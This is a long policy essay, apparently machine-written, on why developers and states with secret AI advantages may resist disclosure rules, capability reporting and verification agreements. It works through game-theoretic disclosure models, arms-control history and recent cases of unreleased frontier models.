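# Secrecy as an obstacle to AI transparency and verification agreements

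## The argument and the terms it needs

Proposals for governing advanced AI usually require someone to disclose information. Some American states already make large AI developers publish safety documents, and researchers have designed schemes for rival governments to check each other's data centres. One objection to such proposals is that an advantage in AI may last only while it is secret, because rivals who learn of it can copy it or build a defence against it. The holder of such a secrecy-dependent advantage has a reason to resist disclosure, even when an agreement would benefit every party if it could be carried out without exposing anything.

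Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Some AI advantages last only while they stay hidden.
2. Disclosure rules (legal or agreed duties to publish information or give it to an authority), capability reports and inspections tend to reveal them.
3. The holder expects to lose more from that exposure than it gains from the agreement.
4. No available method of verification separates proof that a party kept the rules from the secret it wants to protect.

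So holders refuse such agreements, or dilute them with exemptions that leave the secret outside, or sign and cheat.

The premises depend on one another. If a party could prove that it kept the rules without revealing anything else, it would lose almost nothing through exposure, and the comparison of losses and gains would probably favour signing. That comparison also varies by party and over time, so a developer with a fresh breakthrough may have more to lose than to gain by signing, but the same developer may not a year later. The conclusion can hold even if only one party has a secret, because a single holdout can block an agreement that needs all the leading developers or states to join.

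### What a frontier developer has

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, defines general-purpose AI systems roughly as programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many different tasks, such as writing text or computer code. At the centre of such a system is a model, whose core is a very large collection of numbers called weights. The weights help determine how the model turns an input into an output. To set them, the developer trains the model by running data through it, measuring how far the output falls short, adjusting the weights slightly, and repeating this an enormous number of times.

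A trained model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies it and has the chips and software to run it can use the model without paying to train it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts weights, along with algorithms and data, among the industry's highly sensitive information.

Training takes compute, the computing work that AI chips do, which is often counted in arithmetic operations. The word can also mean the chips themselves. California's SB 53, a 2025 law whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained one or begun to. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips running constantly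 at full speed would take a little under four months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training on this scale occupies buildings and draws a lot of power, so it is hard, though not impossible, to hide. Knowledge of what the finished model can do is much easier to hide, because it may be known only to the people who tested the model.

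A developer's best system is often one that nobody outside the company can use. This is partly because testing a model before release takes time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of systems that developers deploy only in-house, reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had its GPT-4 model available internally for six months before release. The study also gives commercial motives for waiting longer. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more to its owner as a researcher than as a product, and keeping it in-house prevents competitors from using it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* says that a company in that position "has every reason to guard that advantage jealously".

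By 2026 developers were also keeping models unreleased because they were dangerous. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of these, a research version of Claude, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. Other models are experiments that the developer never meant to sell. Anthropic described its internal "Model 2" that way in August 2026, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), though its staff were using the model heavily for coding and generating data.

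Secrecy need not be the motive in any of these cases. Anthropic itself disclosed that Model 2 existed, and Mills's sources described worries about safety. But a developer's public products are a poor guide to what it has, whatever its motive for holding back. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem for regulators, because they need information about internal systems to oversee them, but only oversight could compel developers to provide it.

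### A, B and the flaw-finder

Suppose party A secretly has an AI system that is far better than any other at finding software flaws, meaning mistakes in a program that let an outsider break into the computers running it. A flaw is useful to an attacker until the program's maker learns of it and users install the repair. Party B, a rival, does not know A's system exists. B proposes an agreement under which each side reports the dangerous capabilities of its AI systems, released or not. A and B could be companies under one government, or states with no government above them.

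Something close to this happened in spring 2026. In March, Fortune (2026) quoted a leaked Anthropic draft that described an unannounced model, Mythos, as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that on April 7 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, announced that the model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and started Project Glasswing, a programme to help defenders repair the affected systems.

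So Anthropic held the kind of advantage A has and disclosed it publicly. The leak does not fully explain the disclosure, because the draft already included a plan to give defenders a head start. The case is evidence against any version of the argument that assumes holders always keep quiet. It is weaker evidence against the version above, because Anthropic wanted the flaws repaired and A may not.

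### Who learns what

B's proposal, as stated, leaves open who receives the reports, and A's answer may well turn on that.

If the parties publish, everyone learns the same thing at once, including defenders who can repair software and rivals who want to catch up. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, though the developer may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law defines deployment as making the model available to a third party for purposes other than mainly evaluation. A could therefore keep its flaw-finding model in-house for years without having to publish such a report.

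Confidential reporting gives the information to fewer people. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests. An official might therefore learn something about A's system without B learning anything, if the office kept the summaries secret.

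Developers also disclose confidential material voluntarily. Anthropic redacted passages from the public version of a 2026 risk report where they would have increased the risk of misuse or exposed commercially sensitive material, but arranged for internal and some external reviewers to see them. The evaluation group METR received a nonpublic supplement for its review of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also shows how much the recipient of a capability report depends on the sender. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for its models, so the company judged what they could do mainly from a survey of 16 of its own staff. An outsider can read the results of such a survey but cannot easily repeat it.

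Between states, there may also be no recipient for confidential reports that both sides trust. A fears reporting directly to B, and reporting to an international body is safer only if B cannot get at that body's files.

Inspection reduces dependence on the sender because the inspector checks in person. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that countries could start simple physical inspections immediately. Foreign inspectors would count the chips in a data centre and set up cameras to check that the chips stay there. They argue that this kind of access can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready yet.

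Inspectors who are given access also gain collateral information, meaning whatever they learn beyond whether the host kept the rule. Someone who came to count chips may also notice how A has connected them, or how the building is guarded. Access that proves compliance also reveals things the other side can exploit. This problem, called the transparency-security trade-off, is an old one in arms control. Baker and colleagues write that avoiding leaks that create serious security risks has been politically crucial to international verification, and that avoiding leaks of trade secrets has also mattered, but less.

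Verification means using evidence rather than trust to check that a party keeps an agreed rule. Inspection is one way to do this, but ideally the verifier (the party that checks) learns only whether the prover (the party being checked) complied.

In Baker and colleagues' account of verifying rules about large-scale computing, the prover declares what it did with its chips, and the verifier tests whether the declaration is true and the work permitted. The verifier also has to establish that there is no undeclared compute, which could be unexplained time on known chips or an undisclosed data centre. Scher and Thiergart describe protected computing environments for testing a rival's model. These run only code that both sides have approved, and give neither side the other's sensitive data.

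If tools like these worked against a determined state, the fourth premise would be false for every rule they covered. They do not seem to have been that good in 2025. Baker and colleagues judged that year that, until research advanced substantially, a cheating party could probably get around the methods built into chips or attached to them. Interviews and whistleblower programmes were closer to ready, but their effectiveness was uncertain. The researchers could still sketch a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they had identified, so the premise looks much stronger as a claim about the available tools than about what is possible.

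B's proposal is harder than a rule about chips because complying requires A to reveal that it has a system remarkably good at finding flaws. Even if a verifier learned only that A had reported truthfully, someone would still have the contents of the report.

### What A stands to gain and lose

Disclosing the system can hurt A in two ways. Once B knows about it, B can search its own software for flaws and repair those that A might have wanted to use. B can also try to build its own flaw-finder. It can start without technical details, because knowing that such a system is possible is enough to decide where its researchers should spend their time. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Ding notes that public records cannot establish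 whether Anthropic's April announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

A also has to worry about what it gets in return. B may report that it has nothing dangerous, and a false report would look the same as a true one. Without verification, A has given up a real advantage for a claim it cannot check.

However, A could also benefit from reporting the flaw-finder. A probably runs much of the same software as everyone else, so repairs that follow from its report would protect A too. A may also learn of an unknown capability of B's, and it would have some warning before B's next dangerous system. If an accident with that system would hurt both of them, the warning is useful to A even if A cares only about itself. Refusing to sign also carries a risk, because B will wonder why A turned down a reciprocal offer and may speed up its own development out of suspicion. A could avoid that suspicion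 by signing and omitting the flaw-finder from its report, but only until somebody leaks the omission.

Ding formally modeled a similar choice, in which a laboratory A can issue a verified warning about a hazard and a competitor B decides whether to accelerate. The warning contains nothing about A's research progress, but B infers that A is more likely to be advanced, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. An advanced laboratory has more to lose if B accelerates, so when warnings risk causing that, it stays silent more often than a less advanced one. In the equilibrium where warnings occur, advanced laboratories still issue some, because a warning also prompts defenders to act, which benefits A.

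This supports only the weaker conclusion that holders of an advanced lead disclose less often, while the four premises lead to the conclusion that they refuse. It also matches B's proposal only loosely, because Ding's laboratories warn voluntarily and get no report back from the competitor, whereas A would be trading its report for B's.

How much A loses when the flaws are repaired worldwide depends on what A wants the flaw-finder for. A software company that mainly wants to keep its customers' systems secure loses little, and its remaining worry is that B will catch up commercially. An intelligence service that planned to use the flaws to break into B's networks loses nearly all of the system's value.

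## Advantages that last only while they are hidden

Almost any advantage is worth more while rivals do not know about it. A new tank does the most damage when nobody expects it, but it still works after the enemy has seen it. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) contrast such weapons with what they call clandestine capabilities, which may not work at all once an adversary knows about them. These capabilities exploit a weakness that the adversary can fix once it learns of it.

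The first premise of the argument also covers secrecy-dependent advantages that can shrink or end when rivals copy them. A countermeasure, such as a repair to a software flaw, stops a capability from working, whereas imitation only removes its owner's lead. If a rival copies a cheaper way of training models, the method saves its inventor as much money as before, but the inventor can no longer use it to undercut that rival. In *Selective Disclosure*, a study of American defence strategy, Mahnken (2020) writes that armed forces hide capabilities that an enemy could counter quickly or cheaply, and breakthroughs that they do not want others to emulate. In both cases, secrecy mainly delays the rival's response.

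Copying an idea usually takes longer than fixing a known weakness. Bostrom (2017) points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that because an idea takes effort to copy and implement, its originator may have an effective monopoly for a time even after publishing it. Even brief exclusive knowledge can be profitable, for instance to a trader who knows that a market-moving technology has become feasible.

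Trade-secret law uses a similar test. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information qualifies only if it is not generally known, has economic value to its holder because the public does not know it, and is protected by reasonable precautions. The article adds that most firms simply assert trade secrecy, even where the information may not qualify. So a developer's objection to disclosure is weak evidence that it has an advantage that depends on secrecy.

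### What a rival can learn

Bostrom treats openness as having several dimensions, including source code, science, data and capabilities, because they do not all have the same strategic effects. Secrecy can be divided up in the same way:

| What a rival learns | What the rival can do | What the holder loses |
|---|---|---|
| That the project exists | Start a similar project, or check its own defences | Part of its head start |
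| What level the system has reached | Decide how much to spend on catching up or on defence | Surprise, and more of its head start |
| The method | Build its own version, given enough chips and skilled staff | Most of any lead that rested on the method |
| The weights | Run the same model without training it | Its lead from that model, but not necessarily from the next one |
| What the holder uses the system for | Repair the particular flaw or change the particular code | That use, often completely |

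Capability reports mainly reveal the level a system has reached, which some researchers expect companies to hide. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house. Only 20% expected a public release. Companies could also sell a weaker version and keep the full one. Participants also mentioned reasons secrecy might fail, namely the pressure to make money from models, insiders who leak milestones, and a culture of boasting. These are the forecasts of a small group, but they suggest that AI companies would find it hard to hide a system's level for long.

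Methods can leak when researchers change jobs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that confidentiality agreements do not stop researchers from taking general insights and tacit skills with them, so breakthroughs rarely stay in one institution. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that a meaningful part of the gains in algorithmic efficiency is proprietary, which implies that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. Both could be right if researchers take general ideas with them but not the details that make those ideas work. The second finding probably deserves more weight on how fast methods spread, because it comes from an attempt to measure developer-specific gains rather than from the fact that researchers change jobs.

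A rival may not need the method or the weights if it can use the model. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that this recovers most of a frontier model's value. Imitation transfers the stronger model's answers but not its ability to recover from mistakes, which matters in long tasks. The most valuable training data would be the model's intermediate reasoning, not its final answers. Developers also slow down accounts that seem to be extracting data automatically. Distillation requires access to a model's outputs, so a developer can prevent outsiders from distilling its model by keeping it in-house.

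### When states reveal what they could hide

States sometimes reveal such advantages, partly because a hidden weapon cannot deter anyone. Mahnken quotes Ronald Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, as saying, "There's no deterrence in a black program", meaning a secret one. The Soviet Union built Perimetr, which Mahnken compares to the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, and for some time told nobody about it. Lewis's *Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation* (1989), a study for the US Air Force by the American research organisation RAND, examines the deliberate revelation of hidden capabilities.

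The most developed account is *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), by the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long. They point out that an enemy will probably not believe a state that merely says it can disable the enemy's missiles, but may learn enough from proof to fix the weakness. Most earlier scholarship concluded that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long argue that long peacetime competition can make revealing them worthwhile.

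In International Security's 2021 podcast episode *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, Long explained why it matters when a state reveals a capability. In a major war, a state uses what it has. In a crisis, revealing a capability may make the adversary back down, but the adversary can then repair its weaknesses and return to the dispute two years later. Unless the state has secured a lasting political gain, it has given up its advantage for a short delay. It has more chances to secure such gains in peacetime competition, for example by influencing what forces the adversary builds.

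Whether a state reveals a particular capability depends on two variables. Uniqueness is whether the state has other ways of doing the same job, and responsiveness is how easily the adversary can fix the weakness the capability exploits. States hide unique capabilities that an adversary could easily counter. They lose little by revealing replaceable ones that would take a long time to counter. Mixed cases are harder to predict.

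The main test of this theory is American tracking of Soviet nuclear-missile submarines. In the 1960s the tracking could warn the United States of a major war, which other sources could not easily do, and American officials thought the Soviets could counter it fairly easily, for instance by making their submarines quieter. The United States kept the tracking secret until John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy revealed it to the Soviets, who then built longer-range missiles and kept the submarines close to home, where their own forces could protect them. The United States took years to recover part of its tracking capability. In the 1980s American admirals discussed the recovered capability much more openly, including in testimony to Congress, because they had become confident the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines even if they knew a lot about the tracking.

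The same capability therefore went from hidden to advertised as the expected Soviet response got slower, which is good evidence for the theory. It is less certain how much damage Walker's leak did, because some of the Soviet retreat to home waters might have happened without it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, explains the retreat partly by longer missile ranges, which let the Soviet navy follow an old preference for defence.

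Green and Long's shorter cases also fit this pattern, though the evidence for them is weaker. According to East German intelligence sources, a secret American programme called CANOPY WING aimed to disrupt Soviet military command in the early 1980s. The Soviets could apparently have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so the United States had a strong reason to keep the programme secret. By contrast, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepts of Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures.

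A state can also reveal what a weapon can do while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft could evade radar, while apparently feeding them false information about the technology. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth aircraft. Holmes argues more generally that states need not choose between concealing and revealing, since a navy can show that it can hit ships at long range and still keep the technical data secret. He adds that crews who cannot practise openly with a secret weapon may use it badly. Mahnken gives the example of the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun that France developed so secretly that it had little effect in the Franco-Prussian War.

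Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) replied to Green and Long in the same journal. Their reply, *Correspondence*, took up the risk of technological diffusion, in which a technology spreads beyond its developer. This risk is central for AI, and Green and Long's two variables do not capture it well. Uniqueness is about what else the holder has, and responsiveness is mostly about how fast the target can repair its weakness. A capability could score well on both and still be bad to reveal, because a third country might learn to build it.

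All of this weakens the claim that holders of a secret advantage always prefer silence, but it is weaker evidence that they would accept a disclosure rule. In the cases where the United States revealed something on purpose, it chose what to reveal, when to reveal it, and how much misleading detail to include. A rule would take away most of those choices.

### Five possible AI advantages

An AI system that finds software flaws gives its holder both the flaws it has already found and the ability to find more. The advantage from a known flaw depends almost entirely on secrecy, because others can repair the flaw once they learn of it, but the system can still find new ones. Its holder can therefore disclose the flaws and keep the system, roughly as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, although rivals may then build their own systems.

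A codebreaking method depends more heavily on secrecy. A target that learns someone is reading its messages can change its code, and the method then works only on messages recorded before the change. A company might make the change in a week by updating its software, whereas the Soviet air-defence forces would have needed longer to change equipment and habits across a large bureaucracy. If the codebreaker uses the same code, publishing the method also exposes its own messages until it switches.

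A developer with a more efficient training algorithm can lose its advantage if rivals copy the algorithm. Rivals have no countermeasure that would stop the developer from training efficiently, and to adopt the algorithm themselves they probably need to know the method, not just that one exists. Even if they adopt it, the developer may keep part of its lead. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up with the frontier, cites research finding that many algorithmic improvements help more when a developer has more compute. A developer with far more chips than its rivals would gain more from such an algorithm even if everyone had it. According to the paper, secret innovations could slow the catching up considerably, but it should continue in the long run as long as shared progress does not stop completely.

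A system that designs proteins for medicines depends less on secrecy than it appears to. A drug works whether or not competitors know how its maker designed it, and a patent can protect the drug after publication. Competitors could copy the design system, but Bostrom notes that an inventor can still profit from a published idea if it owns something the idea makes more valuable, such as ore deposits that a new mining technique opens up. For a drug developer, those assets could be laboratories and experience with clinical trials. Someone who used the same system to design a toxin would depend more on secrecy, because defenders who learned of the toxin could prepare a test or a treatment.

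A large stock of chips barely fits the definition. Learning that a rival has 100,000 more chips may persuade a developer to order more, and a hostile state may want to know where the chips are, but the owner keeps its computing power. This exception seriously limits the first premise, because *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes advances at the frontier mainly to growth in training compute, by a factor of close to 5,000, and only modestly to shared algorithmic progress or developer-specific technology. If that is right, much of a leading developer's advantage would survive disclosure, although the building housing the chips may contain other secrets.

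### What disclosure costs, and who resists

How much the holder of an advantage loses by disclosing it depends on whether the advantage relies on secrecy and on how long the secret would otherwise have lasted.

Suppose an advantage is worth 10 a month to its holder, and lasts 20 months if it stays hidden but only 2 months if the holder discloses it. The holder gets 200 by keeping it secret and 20 by disclosing it, so disclosure loses the holder 180. If a rival would discover the advantage after 3 months anyway, secrecy is worth only 30, and disclosure loses the holder only 10. If an agreement requires disclosure and is otherwise worth 50 to the holder, the holder would refuse it in the first case and sign it in the second, even though the advantage is equally powerful in both.

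In general, the loss from disclosure is the monthly value multiplied by the difference between the hidden lifetime and the disclosed lifetime. The holder has to guess the hidden lifetime in advance. If it thinks 3 months and 20 months are equally likely, its expected loss is 95, so it still refuses an agreement worth 50.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, built a formal model of a closely related choice. Someone holds a way into a target's computers and must decide each year whether to use it or wait for a more important occasion. Persistence, P, is the probability that an unused way in still works next year. Stealth, S, is the same probability if the holder uses it. The holder picks a threshold T and acts only when the stakes, s, reach it. If G(T) is the average gain from acting and w discounts next year's gains, the value of the way in is:

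V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

In the worked example, the stakes in each period are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, the discount factor w is 0.9, and using the access halves its chance of lasting to the next period. If unused access has a 0.9 chance of lasting (its persistence), the holder should use it only when the stakes are at least 3, and its expected total value V is 6.52. If persistence is 0.1, the holder should use it whatever the stakes, and V is 3.66.

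A holder that leaves the way in unused this year keeps a future value of wPV. If disclosure leads the target to close it before next year, the holder loses that value. The loss is about 5.3 when persistence (P) is 0.9 and about 0.3 when it is 0.1. As in the invented example, the loss depends mostly on the chance that the secret would have lasted without disclosure.

Some software flaws used to be likely to stay secret for years. Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that, over three years, other people independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the hundreds of vulnerabilities found in Chrome and Firefox. That figure predates AI systems that can search code at scale. If several developers now use capable AI systems to search the same programs, the flaws each one finds should stay secret for less time, so each has less to lose by reporting them.

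The parties with most reason to resist disclosure are therefore those who think nobody is close behind them and whose rivals could respond quickly once told. Those with the most powerful systems overall may have less reason, because a small developer whose lead rests on one clever training method could lose more than a larger one whose lead rests on chips. Mahnken also considers how quickly the holder of an advantage can take the next step in the competition. A developer that expects a much better model in four months loses little by describing its current one.

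Holders can also wrongly believe that their secret is still safe. The United States took a while to work out what Walker's spy ring had given away, and in the meantime it was guarding a secret that the Soviets already had. An AI developer could likewise refuse an agreement in order to protect something its main rival already knows. Other parties would find it hard to correct the developer without revealing what they know.

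Under Axelrod and Iliev's model, announcing a disclosure rule long before it takes effect could also be risky. A holder of software flaws would know that they will soon be worthless, which is equivalent to low persistence. In the model, low persistence lowers the threshold for using the flaws, so the holder might use them before the deadline in disputes where it would otherwise have held them back.

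## Why a developer may stay silent about a breakthrough

Staying silent about an advantage helps only if rivals infer nothing from the silence. The economic theory of disclosure started from an argument that people would infer something. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one furnace has a low lifetime cost. A sensible customer will wonder what the salesman's other charts look like.

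Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the general argument in 1981. Suppose ten firms sell products whose quality runs from 1 to 10. Each firm can prove its quality for free, and buyers know this but can't see the quality themselves. If every firm stays silent, buyers assume the average, 5.5, so the firms with quality 6 or more prove theirs. Buyers then assume that a silent firm has the average quality of the remaining five, 3, so firms 4 and 5 prove theirs too. The average of those left is now 2, so firm 3 does the same, and then firm 2. Only the worst firm has nothing to gain from proving its quality, and buyers can work it out anyway. Economists call this process unraveling.

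If AI developers were in this position, they would volunteer everything, and disclosure rules would be unnecessary. In *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*, Suijs (1999) points out that the existence of such rules suggests firms have reasons to withhold information, and compares two explanations.

The simpler explanation, from Robert Verrecchia in 1983, is that disclosure costs money, for instance because the firm has to pay an auditor to make its statement credible. Suppose a firm's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and disclosure costs C. If firms worth less than some value d stay silent, investors value a silent firm at the average for that group, d/2. A firm worth exactly d gets d − C by disclosing, so it is indifferent between disclosure and silence when d = 2C. Firms worth less than 0.2 therefore stay silent if disclosure costs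 0.1, and all firms do if it costs 0.5 or more.

However, a developer with a secret breakthrough is hiding good news, while these silent firms are hiding bad news. Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 model explains the developer's silence better because it adds an opponent, such as a competitor, that will harm the firm if it believes the firm's value is above a threshold.

Suppose disclosure is free, the opponent acts if it thinks the firm is worth at least 0.7, and its action costs the firm 0.5. In one equilibrium, firms worth less than 0.4 or between 0.7 and 0.9 stay silent. The average value of a silent firm is then 0.4, so the opponent leaves silent firms alone. A firm worth 0.8 would be left with 0.3 if it disclosed its value, so it prefers to stay silent and be valued at 0.4. A firm worth 0.95 discloses despite the cost, because it would still be left with 0.45.

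The valuable firms in this model can hide only because unimpressive firms are silent too. If only valuable firms stayed silent, the opponent would attack every silent firm. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, because no firm gains from silence if everyone takes it to mean the worst. A competitive cost therefore allows silence but does not guarantee it. Suijs finds that full disclosure is no longer an equilibrium when disclosure also has a fixed cost, however small.

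Unraveling also fails when the audience cannot tell whether the sender has anything to disclose. This is probably normal for unreleased AI systems. Outsiders rarely know which models a developer has trained or what the test results were, so they can't infer much from its silence.

### What a rival infers from a warning

In Ding's model, a warning from laboratory A prompts defenders to act, but it also gives a competitor, B, a hint that A's research is advanced. A knows what its tests have found and how advanced its research is. B sees only whether A issues a warning, and then either keeps to its research schedule or speeds up, for example by bringing forward a training run.

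Suppose 30% of A's evaluations find a danger (p = 0.3). A is advanced with probability 0.6 (q) when they do and 0.1 when they don't. Accelerating is worth 10 to B if A is advanced, because there is a contested market to catch up in, and nothing if A is not. Either way, accelerating also reduces B's payoff by 3, or by 4 if the danger is confirmed, because rushing is then riskier. After a warning, B therefore gains from accelerating only if it puts the probability that A is advanced above 0.4, a threshold Ding calls u. With no news, B puts the probability at 0.25 and would lose 0.8 on average by accelerating, so it keeps to its schedule.

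A's side of the model has three quantities:

- b is A's return from reporting, which includes both the benefit of the defenders' work and any outside reward.
- k is A's cost of reporting, such as independent checks and the removal of details that attackers could use. It is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C, and here C = 10.
- K is what A loses if B accelerates. It is 3 for an advanced laboratory (K_H) and 1 for a less advanced one (K_L), because the advanced one has a more valuable lead.

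If B accelerates after a fraction x of warnings, A reports when k is at most b − Kx. This limit is lower for an advanced laboratory whenever x is above zero.

Suppose b is 2.3 and B accelerates after every warning. No advanced laboratory would report, since it would lose 3 to gain 2.3. Every warning would then come from a less advanced laboratory, so B would have no reason to accelerate. If B instead never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would report 23% of their findings. B would then see a 60% chance that a warning came from an advanced laboratory, and it would want to accelerate.

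The equilibrium lies between these, where warnings leave B exactly indifferent. Using Bayes' rule to set its belief equal to u gives

x = b/b†, where b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u)

as long as b is below b†. With these numbers b† is 4.6, so at b = 2.3 B accelerates after half of all warnings. Advanced laboratories report 8% of their dangerous findings and less advanced ones 18%.

Reporting costs explain most of this silence. Even if B never reacted, they would keep both kinds of laboratory silent about 77% of their findings. Fear of B removes about two thirds of the warnings that advanced laboratories would otherwise issue, and about a fifth of those from the other laboratories. These proportions depend entirely on the numbers chosen, but they show why a regulator who sees a laboratory withhold a finding can't assume that it is protecting a lead, since it may just have found reporting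 too expensive.

The model also has an equilibrium in which nobody warns, if b is no more than K_L. If a laboratory did warn, B would think the laboratory was advanced, and B would accelerate. Ding argues that this equilibrium is fragile because less advanced laboratories have more to gain from speaking first, so B should realise that an unexpected warning probably comes from one of them.

### Rewards, confidential reports and compulsory publication

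Rewarding warnings, perhaps with money or with lighter penalties for laboratories that report, produces more warnings in the model but also makes B more aggressive. A larger reward leads more of the advanced laboratories to report, so each warning gives B a stronger reason to accelerate. B then accelerates more often, which discourages enough advanced laboratories from reporting to bring B's belief back down to 0.4.

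The other remedy is a confidential channel that reaches defenders without B seeing it. The table compares the starting case with a larger reward (b = 3.45) and with a confidential channel that returns 2.0 to A while a public warning still returns 2.3. In the last row, a public warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points and acceleration raises it by 4, as in Ding's numerical example. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders and lowers the probability by 1.8 points.

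| | Starting case | Larger reward | Confidential channel added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories' findings reported publicly | 8% | 12% | 9.8% |
| Advanced laboratories' findings reported confidentially | – | – | 10.2% |
| Other laboratories' findings reported publicly | 18% | 27% | 22% |
| B's belief that a laboratory issuing a public warning is advanced | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Public warnings after which B accelerates | 50% | 75% | 10% |
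| All evaluations after which B accelerates | 1.8% | 4.05% | 0.44% |
| Change in accident probability, percentage points | −0.036 | 0 | −0.148 |

The larger reward raises the number of warnings by half but more than doubles how often B accelerates, and the extra danger cancels the whole safety benefit. An official would think the policy had worked if they checked only the number of warnings, their accuracy, and the kinds of laboratory that sent them.

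The confidential channel works much better because advanced laboratories can use it whenever they fear B's response. B then accelerates after fewer public warnings, so some advanced laboratories still choose to warn publicly. Both kinds of laboratory report more in total. This assumes that confidential reports don't leak to B, which depends on who receives them.

In this model, when nobody pays A to report, any warning A issues reduces the risk of an accident. A suffers from an accident too, so it has no reason to issue a warning that would provoke more danger than it prevents. A real laboratory might still issue one if the warning protected its own users and most of the harm from a faster race fell on other people.

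If publication were compulsory, B would see every dangerous finding, including those that advanced laboratories now withhold. Its belief after a report would therefore be 0.6, and it would accelerate every time. With the figures above, B would accelerate after 30% of evaluations, and accident probability would rise by 0.3 percentage points. If the law instead required a confidential report of every finding and none leaked, accident probability would fall by 0.54 percentage points. The case for compulsory reporting therefore depends heavily on whether rivals can read the reports. Both calculations leave out Ding's point that a reporting duty may change which tests laboratories choose to run.

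Ding's paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate any of these quantities from the behaviour of real laboratories. Its results depend mainly on two assumptions, that B gains more from accelerating when A is advanced and that A loses more from B's acceleration when A is advanced. The result that B's belief stays exactly constant is less robust, because it requires every competitor to have the same threshold. If competitors face different costs of accelerating, a larger reward raises the belief somewhat, though by less than if competitors didn't respond. Rewards still increase both warnings and acceleration in that case.

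### When an announcement discourages a rival

If A's lead is so large that B can't catch up, learning about it gives B a reason to spend its money elsewhere. Ding notes that the results then reverse, and cites two 2026 working papers about such cases. Kocourek and Kováč study when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing. Shao and colleagues study milestones that show both that a goal is feasible and that the firm reaching them is further ahead. They find that firms disclose these milestones when the deterrent effect is stronger.

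The earlier paper *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) explains how the deterrence works. It considers two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent, and that can prove they have made the first without giving away the technology. One example is Samsung's video of a working folding phone. A firm still looking for its first breakthrough works less hard when it learns that its rival already has one, because its own next success is worth less. But a firm that has also made its first breakthrough works harder, because it now knows that the race is close.

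A firm therefore benefits from announcing a breakthrough only when its rival has probably not succeeded yet and is unlikely to do so soon. Kocourek's numerical results fit this. Firms reveal a first breakthrough immediately if the research is very hard and never if it is easy. Once one firm has revealed a breakthrough, the other keeps its own progress secret permanently. A firm also cannot credibly show that it has not made a breakthrough, so a rival's claim to have nothing is weak evidence here too.

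Firms in this model still have a reason to oppose a disclosure rule. However hard the research is, they do better when each can choose whether to reveal its progress than when everyone's progress is public.

In some other models of research races, firms keep secrets for reasons that don't involve safety warnings. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018), firms don't know whether the first stage of a project can be solved at all. A firm that solves it early discloses the solution to secure the reward for that stage, but a firm that solves it late stays silent, hoping its rival will soon decide the problem is impossible and give up. An AI developer might stay silent for the same reason if its competitors were about to abandon an approach it had just got working.

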